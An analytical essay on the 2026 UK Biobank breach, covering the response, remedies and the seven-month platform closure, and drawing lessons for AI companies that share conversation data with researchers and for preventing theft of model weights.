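UK Biobank opened an incident within an hour of the email and notified the data protection regulator, the ICO, on April 17. Its own board did not learn of the breach until April 21, a week after the email. The government, which had learned on April 20, helped get Alibaba to remove the listings and search automatically for new ones.

On April 23 a minister announced the breach in the House of Commons, and UK Biobank closed the platform at the government's request. UK Biobank had agreed not to tell participants before the minister spoke. It then took until May 7 to send emails and letters to about 425,000 people, partly because it had no valid email address for 112,000 of them. Many therefore learned about the breach from the news, and UK Biobank found that the timing caused more dissatisfaction than anything else. By May 22, 158 participants had confirmed they were withdrawing,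 fewer than one in 2,500 of those it could contact.

The ICO sent questions, which UK Biobank answered by the May 5 deadline. The ICO's criminal investigators began a separate enquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank had committed an offence. UK Biobank also reported the breach to the Charity Commission, its research ethics committee and the Human Tissue Authority. The June report mentions no penalty against UK Biobank from any of these bodies. The organisations that supply UK Biobank's health records had more immediate power, because it can't release newly linked records until it puts in place the security measures it agreed with them.

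Some in Parliament thought the sanctions against the hospitals were weak. In the Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026), one MP noted that UK Biobank had blocked the hospitals' access and asked, "is that it?" A ban matters to an institution that depends on the data, but it has little effect on someone who has already left with a copy.

The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations in June and criticised UK Biobank for moving too slowly to police researchers. But the committee was not well placed to judge independently, because one of its members chairs the access committee and its secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, whom it also interviewed. An AI company has more to lose from a harsh finding than UK Biobank, so outsiders should run any inquiry into a breach of its data.

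### The remedies

UK Biobank originally planned to reopen in early May and promised participants two new controls: a strict limit on the size of files leaving the platform, and daily monitoring of exports for suspicious behaviour. Neither would have been enough. A list of 500,000 participants' code numbers, with one diagnosis for each, might take up only 10 megabytes. A legitimate table of results for ten million genetic variants could be 50 times larger, so a limit low enough to stop the list would also stop real research. Daily monitoring might catch a thief, but only after the file had left the platform.

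The June report therefore made an output check a condition of reopening. UK Biobank plans to have people check files at first, then move to an automated airlock. It has given dates for the airlock ranging from the end of 2026 to mid-2027. The platform will also control what users can upload.

Old copies are harder to deal with. In April 2026 about 1,200 projects were still entitled to hold downloads, some until April 2027, and about 200 institutions had exemptions from the newer download ban. UK Biobank will ask institutions to confirm deletion and will audit some of them, as its contract allows. Suppose 35 of the 700 institutions that haven't confirmed deletion still have the data. An audit of 70 chosen at random would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of the 35, but would miss 90% of them on average. Auditors could also easily overlook a copy on a student's memory stick.

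UK Biobank now treats posting participants' data online as a material breach of contract, and the review of its access procedures will consider tougher sanctions. Suspending a whole university for one person's mistake is hard on everyone else there, but it gives the university a reason to supervise its researchers. It will also discourage colleagues from reporting leaks if they expect to lose their own access as a result. An anonymous researcher reported the Xianyu listings, for example, and on April 25 another reported that a Chinese training company, MUMDATA, might be using participants' records.

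The dedicated security team may be the most valuable remedy. UK Biobank was already paying a company to monitor the internet and dark web, but none of its controls had picked up the listings. The independent risk expert who advised the Oversight Committee concluded that, without the tip-off, UK Biobank might never have known about the sale.

### The cost of closing everything

UK Biobank ended all analyses running on its research platform, UKB-RAP, on April 23. In a later notice titled *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) promised a phased reopening from September. UK Biobank set three conditions in *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the government bodies that supply health data had to approve, and each institution had to be up to date with its training, annual reports and data deletion.

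In mid-September researchers were still asking for a reopening date in the comments under Collins's notice. On October 22 he announced that an independent security firm had confirmed the platform met its requirements, but the government approvals had not yet arrived, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By November 26 the University of Manchester was inviting its researchers to a briefing on the staged reopening. The platform had been closed for about seven months.

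Nearly 5,000 people had used the UKB-RAP each month, so its closure meant the loss of roughly 35,000 person-months of access. Researchers told UK Biobank about threatened thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funding milestones. UK Biobank extended every project by six months, and Collins promised in *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP* not to charge for storage or interrupted jobs. These measures didn't help a student whose funding ran out in the summer. UK Biobank also stopped accepting new applications and postponed new data until the first half of 2027 (UK Biobank, *When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026).

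The closure most disrupted researchers who had moved to the platform. Teams with older downloads could presumably keep working, although UK Biobank had the least control over their copies.

Closing exports was right, because any user could have taken records out the same way. Stopping all analysis was harder to justify on security grounds alone. UK Biobank's reopening plan let researchers resume analysis before they could download results, and a separate switch for exports might have allowed much the same in April. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that treating every researcher as a risk "would throttle the science", though the scientist thought the June report had avoided this.

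### Oversight after approval

Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the breach to argue that oversight should continue after researchers get access, for as long as anyone holds or uses the data, and that institutions should be accountable for what happens to it. They would keep the review of researchers before access and make later checks proportionate to the risk.

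After approval, UK Biobank required institutions to report every year on their progress, check that everyone with access was registered, and declare that they were following the contract. But an institution that doesn't know a student is using someone else's login will honestly report that it is following the contract. Checks after approval need to include evidence that doesn't come from the people being checked, such as activity logs.

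The main objection to extra checks is that they burden honest researchers, who already wait months for access. Most of these checks should therefore run in the background, and staff should contact a researcher only when something looks wrong.

### A plan for AI data

**Activity logs.** Software should check the secure environment's logs while researchers are working. If someone who planned to read 500 conversations in a month opens them all in one afternoon, it should lock the account until staff have spoken to them. UK Biobank's platform provider supplied logs going back to mid-2024, but they may be incomplete, so the AI company should stage a data theft to check that its own logs record it. An outside custodian should keep the logs, because the company could use them to see which conversations a study critical of it was focusing on.

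**Marker records.** UK Biobank's code numbers helped it trace leaked tables, but a thief could delete such numbers from a chat log. The company should therefore mark each project's data with its own set of invented conversations and search for them online. With 300 markers among 10,000 conversations, a thief who leaked 100 at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one marker. The markers need distinctive invented facts, such as a town that doesn't exist, so that they survive rewording. Researchers should know the data contains markers, and software should exclude them from the results.

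Markers would spoil the evidence in request B, where investigators study what a delivery firm's agents did. The company could instead place a decoy file beside the agents' records. The file would contain a password that opens nothing and raises an alarm if anyone tries it.

The researcher's institution should be liable for the cost of notifying users and for any other harm, up to a fixed sum. Small safety groups couldn't afford that, so the programme would have to buy insurance for them. An institution that reports its own leak within 24 hours should face a lighter penalty, and a researcher who reports one in good faith should keep their access. The company shouldn't decide penalties, because it could use a trivial breach to end an embarrassing study.

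**Notice to users.** An AI company can reach most of its users within a day through their accounts, if someone has kept the codes linking the leaked conversations to those accounts. Speed matters more than it did for UK Biobank, because a thief with the text of a conversation could blackmail the person who wrote it. The company should leave the subject of the conversation out of the notice, since a partner or parent might see it, and could let the user log in to find out. People mentioned in someone else's conversation can't get a personal notice, so the company should also announce the breach publicly.

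**Limited suspension.** The response should match the fault:

| What staff find | What they suspend | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One account is opening far too many conversations | That account | The rest of the project |
| An unregistered person has used a researcher's account | The project, and the institution's other accounts until it has checked them | Other institutions' work |
| One project's marker records appear online | That project | All other projects |
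| Any user could take records out | All exports | Analysis inside the environment |

The company could impose a suspension by itself for three working days, after which the access committee would have to confirm it.

A company that keeps its records in a secure environment can delete a project's workspace, but not the notes, quotations and draft reports that researchers have legitimately taken out. The researchers' institution should list where these are when the project ends, and an outside auditor should visit some institutions at random. A signed statement of deletion is useful because someone can be punished for lying in it, but it can't prove that no other copy exists.

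### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the company can't switch off the copy, update it or restore safeguards that the thief has removed. A court can order a website to take the weights down, but anyone who has already downloaded them can upload them somewhere else. Meta faced this problem after LLaMA's weights leaked, and UK Biobank faces it with any records that buyers may have obtained.

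Changing the original doesn't change a stolen copy. If a participant withdraws, UK Biobank can remove their record from the platform, but a stolen copy still contains it. If an AI company discovers that its model can help someone make a weapon and fixes this, the stolen version can still help. Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but their dangerous abilities remain dangerous even when newer models have them too.

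Markers could help the company recognise stolen weights, but not recover them. The company could give model-hosting sites a hash of its weights so they could block exact copies, though a thief could avoid this by changing a single weight. It could also train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. That response might survive small changes to the weights, but perhaps not further training.

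After a theft, the company should tell the authorities what the model can do, including which of its safeguards a thief could remove. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, software makers need time to fix them. The company should also change any passwords that the model might have memorised.

Prevention matters much more, and limits on export size protect a model far better than they would have protected UK Biobank's data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a limit of 10 megabytes a day, copying the whole model would take about 274 years, while a list of half a million diagnoses could be copied in a day.
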